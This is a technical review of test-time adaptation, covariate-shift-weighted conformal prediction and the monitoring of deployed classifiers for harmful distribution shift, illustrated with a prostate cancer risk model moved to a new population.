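With two classes, the entropy H of a prediction is 0.69 for 50–50, 0.33 for 90–10 and 0.06 for 99–1. Tent changes the classifier to lower the average entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident.

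Wang and colleagues had two reasons to expect that making predictions more confident would also make them more accurate. On corrupted photographs, confident predictions were more often right, and heavier corruption led to higher entropy. But the link is fairly loose. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was 0.22.

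Tent adjusts fewer than 1% of the network's parameters. Many image networks have normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each channel of features, divide by a standard deviation, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Tent discards the means and standard deviations from the source data and recomputes them from each batch of new inputs. It then takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions on that batch. Those predictions are made before the step, so it helps only later batches.

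Tent cannot update on one input at a time. The easiest way to lower the entropy of a single prediction is to put all the probability on the most likely class, which teaches the network nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore used batches of 64 or 128 inputs, whose predictions all depend on the same few parameters. If patients arrive slowly, collecting such a batch could take weeks.

On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, to ordinary photographs, Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from recomputing the normalisation statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on adversarial noise. On the most heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recomputing the statistics alone cut it to 17.3%, so the entropy step contributed a small part of this gain.

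Tent did not help on two test sets that other researchers made by repeating the original collection procedures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These sets are perhaps a better guide to gradual real-world change than artificial fog. When Wang and colleagues applied a classifier trained on handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Entropy minimisation is still the basic objective of most methods for continually changing streams, according to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026). Some recent work examines whether to adapt to each batch at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested a rule that updates the normalisation statistics and averages predictions over each image and its mirror image. The rule worked well when images of different classes arrived together, but when they arrived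 grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.58%, against 50.88% for the unchanged model.

For each batch, the controller PORTAL chooses among several such update rules and the unchanged model. It requests the true labels of a few inputs and uses each label to test all the candidates at once. It stops when more labels could not change the choice or would not be worth their cost. It reached 51.28% on the images grouped by class. PORTAL makes updating at every batch safer, but an owner with no true labels could not use it.

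### Bayesian updates

A standard Bayesian classifier learns nothing from unlabelled inputs because it assumes that the process generating inputs is unrelated to the process labelling them. Zhou and Levine connect the two by adding a prior belief that most inputs have one clear label. This makes parameters θ more probable if they give confident predictions on the new inputs.

During adaptation, their method looks for the parameters that maximise

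log q(θ) − (α/m) Σ H(x_j),

where q(θ) is the Gaussian summary that the method keeps from training, H(x_j) is the entropy of the prediction for the j-th of m new inputs, and α sets the strength of the clear-label assumption. The summary allows the method to adapt the whole network, whereas Tent restricts itself to the scales and shifts. Without it, adapting the whole network on ImageNet-C brought accuracy close to zero for many corruptions. It can also hold the network back. In the move from house numbers to handwritten digits, Zhou and Levine found that removing it worked better, because the summary had kept the parameters too close to their old values.

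They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, running Tent for five passes through the data instead of one raised accuracy from 62.5% to 63.5% but also raised calibration error from 0.228 to 0.259. Their own method, which averages ten adapted networks, had an error of 0.065. Averaging ten networks adapted with Tent gave 0.059, so the improvement came from the averaging, not the stored summary.

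Zhou and Levine adapt to one new distribution. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, extend the idea to a stream by carrying a Gaussian distribution over the adjustable parameters from one batch to the next. Before each batch, the method widens this distribution to allow for drift, and it can also pull the mean back towards the source values. It then moves the mean μ to

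μ − βΣg,

where g is the gradient of the entropy or another label-free loss, Σ is the updated covariance and β sets how far to trust the new data. Parameters that the model is already sure about therefore move little. Tent is the special case that has no pull towards the source and keeps a single best value for each parameter, with no record of how uncertain it is.

In their small simulated examples, the classifier followed the moving data and its uncertainty shrank over time. The drop in uncertainty deserves caution because it comes from the assumption of clear labels, not from new outcomes. For prostate cancer, the model would become more certain about who will die without data on any more deaths.

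On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a version of the method had an accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for Tent and 0.56 for the unadapted network. However, this result provides little evidence about the main idea, because the version tested discarded the covariance from previous steps, and Corrales and Ríos Insua adapted the network to each of the 15 corruptions separately.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) compares frozen forecasting models with the same models plus a small adapter that keeps updating, on data streams with labels. When the true values arrived immediately, the adapter cut the frozen model's error by 15% to 83% in 12 of 15 combinations of model and data stream. In the other three, all on weather data, it multiplied the error by 2.9 to 22. When the true values arrived late, the adapter was worse than the frozen model in all 15. The study did not test unlabelled adaptation, which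 uses different signals, but it shows that frequent updates can stop helping when outcomes are slow to arrive, and in prostate cancer they take years.

### The computing cost

Updating at every input wastes computing power if each update retrains the model on a whole window of data. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) reports that repeated full-window retraining was a substantial burden in experiments on regression streams, while lighter strategies kept training times low and stable. Retraining in those experiments used new labels.

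At each round, Accous updates the ratio and refits the predictor. Updating the ratio takes about fourteen small steps, even after 10,000 rounds. Refitting the predictor takes much more computation because it uses every source case, which in the running example would mean all the American records for each new British patient. Refitting might take seconds for a linear model with a few features. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues kept the feature-extracting layers fixed and refitted only the last linear layer.

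Test-time adaptation takes less computation per input, but its inputs may arrive faster. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) tested methods on a stream that kept delivering inputs while they adapted, so slower methods adapted to fewer inputs. In this test, SHOT, a simple method from 2020, outperformed SAR, a more elaborate one from 2023.

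*Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) extended this to three kinds of time pressure, using ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The unadapted network took 39 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 images. In the first test, a new batch arrived about every 40 milliseconds, and the system missed batches that arrived while it was busy. In the second, predictions lost value with delay and were worth half as much after 50 milliseconds. In the third, each method had one second in total to adapt the model before freezing it. The table gives accuracy after these penalties.

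| Method | Time per batch | No time limit | Constant stream | Value falls with delay | One-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN (normalisation statistics only) | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| SHOT-IM | 121.0 ms | 42.4% | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

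With no time limit, Tent more than doubled the accuracy of the unadapted network. On the constant stream it was less accurate than the unadapted network, because it processed only 41% of the batches. Tent made predictions almost as fast as the unadapted network, but the gradient step afterwards delayed the next batch by 56 milliseconds. AdaBN, which has no gradient step, kept nearly all of its accuracy gain.

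With the one-second budget, most of the methods with gradient steps ran out of time within about 20 batches. This froze the network before its normalisation statistics had settled, and its accuracy was then 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. SHOT-IM avoided this because it keeps the statistics from the source data. An owner who plans to update for a while and then stop should therefore check how the model performs after the last update.

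Across 240 combinations of corruption and time limit, the method that was most often best without a limit came first in only 29. But computation time mattered much less when batches arrived a quarter as often, and the methods then ranked almost as they did without a limit. Sreeram and colleagues reset the models between corruptions and shuffled the images, so their results show the effect of the time limit alone, not how the methods behave on a long, changing stream.

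These limits would not affect a prostate clinic, where patients arrive hours or days apart and a delay of 56 milliseconds, or even several minutes, would not change anyone's treatment. Most of the work would be in checking each new predictor before doctors relied on it. Accous estimates the ratio separately from fitting the predictor, so a clinic could update the ratio for every patient and refit only when the weights on the American records had changed enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues did not test this compromise, but it would keep the estimate of the population current without putting a new model into service after every patient.

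## The case for refreshing only the uncertainty estimates

Some think a clinic that updates its estimate of the population with every patient never needs to refit its model, even occasionally. Under covariate shift, patients with the same record have the same risk as before, so a model that has learned those risks is still right for next year's patients. The mix of patients does affect how often the model is wrong, but the clinic can track that by recalibrating its uncertainty estimates, which doesn't change any predictions.

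### Why the predictor can stay the same

The argument takes covariate shift as given and adds that the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters, θ*, reproduces p(y|x) exactly. The remaining step is a property of the log loss, the penalty −log p_θ(y|x) for having given probability p_θ(y|x) to the outcome that occurred. At any single x, the expected extra loss from using θ instead of θ* is

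E[−log p_θ(Y|x)] − E[−log p_θ*(Y|x)] = KL(p_θ*(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x)) ≥ 0,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. So θ* has the lowest expected loss at every x separately, and therefore the lowest average loss for any mix of patients. If a man of 70 with a PSA of 18 has a 12% risk of dying, the best prediction for him is 12% whether one British patient in ten resembles him or one in two. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives this proof and credits the first analysis to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

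With finite data the owner has only an estimate of θ*, and target inputs might in principle help to improve it. Shimodaira showed that for a correctly specified model and a large sample, no weighting of the source cases beats equal weights. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. They prove that ordinary maximum likelihood on n source cases has an excess loss on the target of about

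Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

and that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely outcomes at the source or target inputs would determine the parameters. For a straight line through the origin, the trace is the average of x² in the target divided by its average in the source. If the target inputs lie twice as far from zero, the excess loss is four times as large, because an error in the slope matters more further out. So the target inputs don't help to choose the parameters, but they do determine how much error to expect. That is a reason to keep the fit and revise the estimate of its accuracy.

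In the Bayesian version of the argument, the posterior probability of θ is proportional to its prior probability times the product of p(y_i|x_i, θ) over the labelled cases. An unlabelled input adds a factor p(x_j), which does not contain θ and cancels, so an exact Bayesian model would not need the British inputs.

Storkey and Sugiyama, whom Chan and colleagues cite on this point, raise the argument in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* mainly to show its limits. It holds if only the inputs change. It fails if the overall share of each outcome changes, or if an unrecorded variable changes and alters both the inputs and the outcomes. Suppose that men diagnosed through screening have a lower risk than men with the same record who came in with symptoms, and that the record omits how they were diagnosed. If British clinics start to screen more, the average risk for a given record falls,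 and the inputs may also shift in a way that reflects this. Storkey and Sugiyama's method assumes that the source data mix two groups with different regressions, only one of which occurs in the target, and uses the target inputs to identify that group. On 100 simulated datasets of this kind, its average squared error was 0.610, compared with 0.799 for importance weighting and 0.881 for a mixture model that ignored the target inputs. Strictly speaking, such a change is concept shift, and the method can correct for it only because it assumes how the hidden groups relate to the inputs.

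The more common reply is that no practical model is correctly specified. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) respond to the criticism that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary. They argue that too complex a model has huge variance, so the owner needs a simpler one, and that even choosing the right complexity by cross-validation requires weights. Zhang and colleagues defend Accous in much the same way.

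Ge and colleagues disagree, arguing that very large models are expressive enough to count as approximately well specified. But their theorem requires a number of source cases that grows with the number of parameters and, in its main form, a training loss with a single minimum. Logistic regression on the American records would probably meet both conditions, but a large neural network would probably meet neither. They also prove that weighted maximum likelihood is the best method in some worst cases when the model is misspecified.

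The choice therefore depends on how wrong the particular model is, and the owner can get some idea of this without target labels. One way is to refit with the current weights and compare the old and new predictors' weighted error on held-out source cases. With so many American patients and only a few features, a moderately flexible prostate model would probably gain little from refitting. On Zhang and colleagues' image streams, however, refitting a linear layer removed errors that recalibration would have left in place while enlarging the prediction sets.

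### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any predictor into one that gives a set of possible outcomes, guaranteed to contain the true one at least a chosen fraction of the time, such as 90%.

1. Set aside some labelled source cases that played no part in training.
2. Score each one by how badly the prediction fitted the outcome. If the model gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.85, the score could be 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
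3. Add one infinite score to stand for the new patient, and find the lowest threshold with at least 90% of the scores at or below it.
4. Work out the score that each possible outcome would have for the new patient, and put every outcome at or below the threshold in his prediction set.

For a man with prostate cancer, the set may contain death, survival, both or neither. If it contains both, the model cannot rule out either outcome at that confidence level.

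The guarantee needs no assumption about the predictor. If the new patient comes from the same population as the held-out cases, his score is equally likely to have any rank among them, so it falls in the lowest 90% at least 90% of the time. Under covariate shift the ranks are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting each held-out score with the density ratio. For a new patient with features x, held-out case i gets the share

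w(x_i) / [Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)],

and the infinite score gets w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold is the 90% point of this weighted list. Coverage is then at least 90% on the target if the ratio is known exactly. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes nothing, so the odds from a classifier that separates source from target inputs will serve as they are.

Suppose nine held-out American patients have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.85, and the owner wants 80% coverage. Without weights, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.40, so the set includes any outcome the model gives a probability of at least 0.60. A 70-year-old man with a predicted 20% risk of death gets a set containing only survival.

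The threshold changes under the weights from the earlier invented example, 2 for men over 80 and 8/9 for everyone else. If the two patients with the highest scores are the only ones over 80, the total weight, including the new patient's, is 11.1. The lowest eight scores hold 74% of it and all nine hold 92%, so the threshold rises to 0.85. The man's predicted risk is still 20%, but his set now contains both outcomes because any outcome with a probability of at least 0.15 is included. If a new patient had a weight of 3, the nine held-out cases would hold only 77% of the total, so the threshold would be infinite and his set would contain both outcomes whatever the model predicted.

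To refresh the sets, the owner re-estimates the ratio from the latest inputs and recalculates the threshold. This takes so little computation that it can be done for every patient, and the validated predictor stays in service.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with five features. In each of 5,000 repetitions, they fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, used another quarter for calibration and sampled a shifted test set from the rest. With a target of 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true ratio and 91.0% with a ratio estimated from the shifted inputs. About 190 unlabelled inputs were enough to estimate the ratio, though this was an easy problem, with few features and a shift of exactly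 the form that logistic regression assumes.

Coverage also varied more between repetitions when they used weights, because a few heavily weighted cases determined the threshold. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

and ordinary conformal prediction with that many calibration cases varied by the same amount. When there was no shift, weights from logistic regression hardly changed the intervals, and those from a random forest made coverage only slightly more variable. An unnecessary refresh therefore did little harm.

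The guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage of 95% for men under 80 and 70% for men over 80 would satisfy it if a fifth of the patients were over 80. Lei and Candès (2020) point out in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* that no method can guarantee useful intervals with the right coverage for every individual without assumptions about the outcomes.

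### The cost of stale weights

If the owner stops refreshing, the weights go stale even though the predictor has not. Lei and Candès give a limit on the damage. They were studying what would have happened to patients under a treatment that some did not receive, where the treated patients serve as the source. Their result covers any weights ŵ that differ from the true weights w. If the goal is coverage of 1 − α, actual coverage is at least

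1 − α − ½ E_source|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The loss is at most half the average gap between the two sets of weights, whatever the predictor and whatever the relation between inputs and outcomes. Now let ŵ be the ratio for the target population at the last refresh, with density p_old, and w the ratio for the population today, with density p_new. The source density cancels:

½ E_source|ŵ(X) − w(X)| = ½ ∫ |p_old(x) − p_new(x)| dx.

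This is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in any group's share of the population. The result holds because the old weights were right for the old population, and the share of patients whose sets miss the true outcome cannot have grown by more than this distance.

Chan and colleagues' rule for retraining uses distance from the source, but the formula does not. So the penalty for stale weights rises even with the influx of men under 50, which the rule would not detect.

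For a single normally distributed feature with a fixed spread, a drift of δ standard deviations gives a distance of 2Φ(δ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second column of the table shows 90% minus this distance.

| Drift since the last refresh, in standard deviations | Guaranteed coverage, from Lei and Candès | Coverage if every miss lies at the end the patients are moving towards |
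|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 70.3% | 78.3% |
| 1 | 51.7% | 61.1% |

If patients' ages were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 years, a tenth of a standard deviation would be about ten months. Half a standard deviation would be four years, which is the gap between the average ages of the American and British patients.

These figures are worst cases, and the second column overstates the loss that the drift can cause. If the old weights were exact, at most 10% of the old population fell outside their prediction sets. The loss is largest when all of those misses are in the top tenth of the feature and the population moves upwards. After a drift of half a standard deviation, 22% of patients lie in that region, so coverage falls to 78%, not 70%. Coverage falls that far only if the prediction sets miss every patient above a cut-off and cover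 everyone below it.

At the other extreme, the sets have 90% coverage for each kind of patient separately. They then have it for every mix of patients, so stale weights do no harm. Lei and Candès prove a version of this called double robustness, in which coverage approaches the target if either the weights or the estimated range of outcomes for each patient is accurate. They therefore start from a model that predicts a separate range for each patient, and use conformal prediction to widen or narrow it. With such a model, coverage depends less on the weights, so they can be older. In simulations with 1,000 cases and up to 100 features, this method gave almost exactly the intended 95% coverage with estimated weights, but the shift was mild, with the largest weight at most twice the smallest.

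Small drifts in many features add up. If 25 independent features each move by a tenth of a standard deviation, the combined drift is half a standard deviation, because the total is the square root of the sum of the squared drifts. The guarantee then falls to 70%, even if 24 of the features have nothing to do with the outcome. Stale weights can also push coverage above 90% when patients move towards cases that the model predicts well, and the prediction sets are then larger than necessary.

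For small drifts, the guarantee falls by about four percentage points for each tenth of a standard deviation of drift. An owner who can accept a loss of two points would therefore refresh after a drift of about a twentieth. But an average taken from 100 new patients is itself typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, so a refresh that used only those patients could add as much error as it removed. The unlabelled inputs can still help the owner choose a good estimator. Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) fit the ratio directly, without estimating either density. They choose the settings by cross-validation on the target inputs, which suits an owner who has many of those and few labelled cases.

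### Repairing the sets without labels

Fresh, accurate weights also have a cost. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, shows that with m held-out cases and exact weights, coverage misses its goal by an amount of order

√((1 + χ²) / m),

where χ² is the source average of w² minus 1. The method behaves as if it had m / (1 + χ²) held-out cases, and no other way of choosing the threshold can do better on every problem. If the target mean is μ standard deviations from the source mean, 1 + χ² is e^(μ²). Ten thousand held-out cases are then worth about 7,800 at half a standard deviation, 3,700 at one and 180 at two. This distance is measured from the source, so frequent refreshing does not reduce it.

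Much of this loss may come from features that do not affect the outcome. Suppose the outcome depends on age, and the British records differ from the American ones only in an administrative code. Full weighting shrinks the effective sample to correct for the code, even though the code has no effect on risk. Pournaderi therefore computes the weights from a summary of the features. In a simulation with 500 held-out cases and χ² of about 500, full weighting gave infinite intervals for 37.8% of test inputs. A one-number summary cut this to 8.0%, with average coverage of 92.3% against a goal of 90%.

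The summary can also hide a shift that matters. For example, the source might contain equal numbers of two kinds of patient with different outcomes, and the target only one kind. If the summary gives both kinds the same value, the inputs seem unchanged, but the relation between the summary and the outcome has changed. Pournaderi proves that coverage falls by no more than the average size of this change, and that no choice of threshold can avoid the problem entirely. He also reports cases in which a summary learned from data failed.

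*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) chooses weights for the held-out cases directly instead of estimating the ratio as a function. It caps each weight and makes the weighted averages of many transformed features match those of the unlabelled target inputs. On benchmarks for predicting molecular properties, this cut the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than half compared with existing methods. Covariate shift is a natural assumption there, because the laws that determine a molecule's properties do not change with the choice of molecules. A selective version also drops target inputs that have too little support in the source data. The remaining prediction sets are more reliable, but the guarantee no longer covers every case. In a clinic, the patients left out would be those least represented in the source data, and they would still need care.

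In classification, unlabelled inputs also provide information through the model's scores, because the owner can calculate the score for every possible outcome without knowing the true one. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use the lowest and highest score for each input to put limits on the unknown distribution of true scores. They then choose weights for the held-out cases that minimise an upper bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all coverage levels. The limits can be wide, since a man with a predicted risk of 12% has a true score of either 0.12 or 0.88. Correia and Louizos found that a narrower pair of limits worked well, one from labels drawn from the model's probabilities and one from labels drawn at random, but these are not guaranteed to enclose the true distribution.

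*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* gives the clearest numbers on how much larger the prediction sets become. Its simplest method treats the model's predicted class as the true label of each target input and calibrates on those labels. The predicted class always has the lowest score of any class, so the threshold comes out too low. The sets then contain at most one class, so their coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy. The improved method keeps the predicted label where the model is confident and substitutes a random class where it is not, which raises the threshold. It uses labelled source data to set the confidence cutoff. The table shows coverage on shifted images against a goal of 80%, with the average number of classes per set in brackets.

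| Images and shift | Source labels | Model's own labels | Own labels with random ones mixed in | True target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mild | 72.1% (0.7) | 78.4% (0.8) | 90.1% (1.0) | 79.8% (0.8) |
| MNIST, severe | 23.9% (0.4) | 33.4% (0.8) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 51.5% (0.9) | 49.5% (0.8) | 90.9% (3.8) | 79.8% (2.3) |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 75.4% (4.5) | 42.0% (0.8) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |
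| CIFAR-100, severe | 56.0% (5.0) | 26.4% (0.8) | 86.1% (24.6) | 79.7% (17.1) |

On the mildly shifted CIFAR-100 images, the repair raised coverage from 75% to 93%, but the sets grew from 4.5 classes to 15.2. Calibration on true labels needed only 5.8 classes to reach the coverage goal. The repaired sets were larger because the method overshot that goal. At equal coverage, they were nearly the same size as the sets calibrated on true labels. On the severely shifted MNIST digits, the method undershot the goal, and nearly half the sets missed the true digit. Without target labels, an owner could not tell whether the method had overshot or undershot.

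In these experiments, the images changed in appearance and became noisier while the class proportions stayed the same, so p(y|x) could change as well. The experiments therefore don't test pure covariate shift, and density ratios would not generally have been enough to correct for the change. An owner who is confident of covariate shift has better reason to use weights, whose guarantee improves as the density ratio is estimated more accurately.

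### Why tracking errors requires outcomes

Other conformal methods need no density ratio because they use past errors to adjust the threshold. After each outcome, they raise the threshold if the prediction set missed it and lower the threshold slightly if the set contained it. For 90% coverage, the upward step is nine times the downward one, so the threshold stops drifting when one set in ten misses. This corrects for both covariate shift and concept shift without distinguishing them.

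But each step depends on whether the set contained the true outcome. In the prostate example, the owner may not learn this for years, and where privacy rules withhold the outcomes, the owner never will. The model's own predictions can't replace the true outcomes, because the predicted outcome has the lowest score. Nearly every set would count as correct, and the threshold would keep falling until the sets were much too small.

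*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes another way to avoid the ratio, using weights that the owner fixes in advance. The weights can favour recent cases over old ones, but only if the recent cases have labels. An owner whose labelled data are all American records from before deployment has no recent labelled cases to favour.

That leaves weighting, whose guarantee relies on the covariate shift assumption. The assumption failed for the Swedish patients because the same Gleason score came to mean a lower risk. In such a case, refreshing the weights gives more influence to old records that overstate the risk.

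## The case for retraining when a harmful shift is detected

A clinic could go on refreshing its weights for years after the covariate shift assumption had failed. Another approach is to leave the model alone, monitor it for signs of harm, and retrain only after an alarm. Each new version takes work to validate and may introduce new mistakes, so an owner who does this wants evidence that the old version has got worse before replacing it. But errors show up only in outcomes, and the clinic may have no outcome data.

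### Why a test for changed inputs is a poor trigger

The simplest monitor is a statistical test of whether new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. It needs no labels, but it also detects harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give an example with two features spread evenly over a square in the source data. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether a point lies inside a quarter circle around one corner. In the target data, the points are concentrated near that corner. The inputs have shifted, but a model that learned this boundary from the source data is still accurate.

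A shift can even lower a model's error rate. In the earlier invented example, the model errs more often on men over 80, so its error rate would fall from 14% to 12% if the British share of such men fell to the American level. A test on patients' ages would still detect this shift.

Tests also become more sensitive as data accumulate. The average of a feature over 10,000 patients is typically off by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, so a test on that many patients would almost certainly detect a drift of a twentieth of a standard deviation. By Lei and Candès's formula, such a drift would lower the coverage of prediction sets by at most about two percentage points.

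Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If the clinic runs it on each month's new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Rerunning a test on a growing dataset has a similar effect. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated up to 1,000 yes-or-no observations and calculated a standard lower confidence limit for the share of yeses, allowing a 10% chance of error. The chance of error stayed within 10% when they calculated the limit once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

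The clinic could make each test stricter to compensate. One standard scheme divides a 5% false-alarm allowance over an endless series of tests, giving each test a smaller share than the one before. The twelfth monthly test would then have a significance level of about 0.02% and would miss many real changes.

### Testing by betting

A different kind of test lets the owner check for a change after every patient. It works like a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. The bettor cannot expect to gain while nothing changes, so a large gain is evidence of a change.

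The observations can be conformal p-values. Each new patient gets a score for how badly the model's prediction fitted his outcome. His p-value is the share of all the scores, his own and the held-out patients', that are at least as large as his, with ties broken at random. If he comes from the same population as the held-out patients, his p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor who expects unusually bad predictions, and so low p-values, can multiply the wealth by 1.5 − p after each patient. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. The bet is fair because the multiplier averages exactly 1 when all p-values are equally likely.

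If the model gets worse and every p-value falls below one half, the multiplier is always above 1 and the wealth typically grows by about 24% per patient. It passes 20 after about 14 patients and 100 after about 21.

If the owner raises an alarm when the wealth reaches c, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/c, however long the monitoring lasts. In a fair game, bettors who stop on reaching c have an average final wealth of at most 1. If more than one bettor in c reached c, the average would exceed 1 even if all the others lost everything. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% with a threshold of 20 and at most 1% with a threshold of 100.

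A bettor who has lost money during a long quiet period takes longer to become rich after a real change. One remedy is to start a new bettor at every time step and add up their wealth. A false alarm is then almost certain eventually, but if the alarm goes off when the total reaches c, the average wait for a false alarm is at least c observations.

### Tracking errors when outcomes arrive

With labels, the owner can monitor the error rate itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas begin with labelled source cases that played no part in training, and use them to calculate an upper limit U on the model's source error. As outcomes arrive for the deployed predictions, their method updates a lower limit L on the error in service. Betting is one way to get this limit. A separate bettor bets against each possible error rate, and the rates whose bettors have not become rich remain plausible. The alarm goes off when

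L > U + ε,

where ε is the rise in error that the owner is willing to tolerate. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds for covariate shift, concept shift and any mixture of them. The loss must have a maximum, as an error rate does.

The method can also handle a population that keeps changing if L is calculated differently. It then tracks the average error since deployment, which responds slowly. If the error rate jumped from 10% to 20% after 1,000 patients, it would take another 1,000 patients for the average to reach 15%. Starting a new test at every time step avoids this delay but gives the weaker guarantee about timing.

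Uncertainty about the source error also raises the threshold for an alarm. In one simulation with 1,000 held-out source cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured source error. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm went off only once the lower limit on the new error was about 7.5 points above the measured source error.

Podkopaev and Ramdas then tested a network trained on clean handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10%. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and moved others sideways or up and down. Only the moved digits consistently set off the alarm, although to a person they arguably look the least damaged. In a second test, they added fog to photographs and tracked the coverage of prediction sets built to contain the right class 90% of the time. Only the densest of three levels of fog consistently cut coverage by more than the five points they allowed.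 Fog did less harm to larger sets built with a 95% target, so an owner who starts with larger sets may have fewer reasons to retrain.

They also tried a conformal betting test of whether the distribution was changing at all. The test's wealth followed similar paths when a class rose from 10% to 45% of the data, which did not harm the classifier, and when it rose from 50% to 85%, which did. When a harmful shift was present from the first observation, the test missed it because nothing changed after that. Tracking the model's error avoids both problems because the error is always compared with the error on the source data.

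The method works even when labels arrive late or cover only some of the cases. In prostate cancer, though, the alarm would be about men the model assessed years earlier, and a clinic that never learns the outcomes could not use the method.

### Detecting harm by disagreement

Detectron tests for harmful covariate shift without labels for the new inputs (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*). It relies on the idea that many classifiers may do equally well on the source data. If some of them disagree with the deployed model about the new inputs, the source data are not enough to determine which predictions are right.

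1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one on the labelled source data. Also reward it for disagreeing with the deployed model on the m new inputs.
2. Give each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1). Disagreeing on every new input is then worth less than getting one more source case right, so the classifier disagrees only where the source data allow it.
3. Train up to four more classifiers in the same way, each on the new inputs where all the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model.
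4. Record the share of the new inputs on which at least one classifier disagreed.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with unseen source cases in place of the new inputs, to find out how much disagreement arises without a shift. Raise the alarm if the new inputs produced more disagreement than 95% of these runs.

A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions, which is higher where the classifiers disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for CIFAR-10, tissue slides from several hospitals and heart disease records from several countries. The table gives the share of 100 random samples in which each method detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

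| Data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Detectron (entropy) | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best of seven other methods | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Tissue slides | Detectron (entropy) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best of seven other methods | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart disease | Detectron (entropy) | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best of seven other methods | 15% | 51% | 98% |

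The best of the other methods varied, so an owner who had to choose one in advance would have done worse than these rows suggest. Detectron's advantage was greatest on the slides and the heart records when there were very few inputs, which suits a clinic that sees a handful of patients a week.

The test does not measure harm directly, since a new classifier may disagree with the deployed model where the deployed model is right. Accuracy had fallen on all three datasets, so the results do not show how often the test raises an alarm when a shift is harmless. However, Ginsberg and colleagues found that disagreement correlated with errors. On the photographs, accuracy rose when they removed the inputs on which the two models disagreed.

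The Detectron paper warns that the method can miss harmful shifts when the class of models is badly chosen. A logistic regression fitted to 240,000 American records can hardly change without fitting them worse. Other logistic regressions that fit those records about as well would therefore make nearly the same predictions for British men, and Detectron would not raise an alarm even if the men's true risk followed a different curve.

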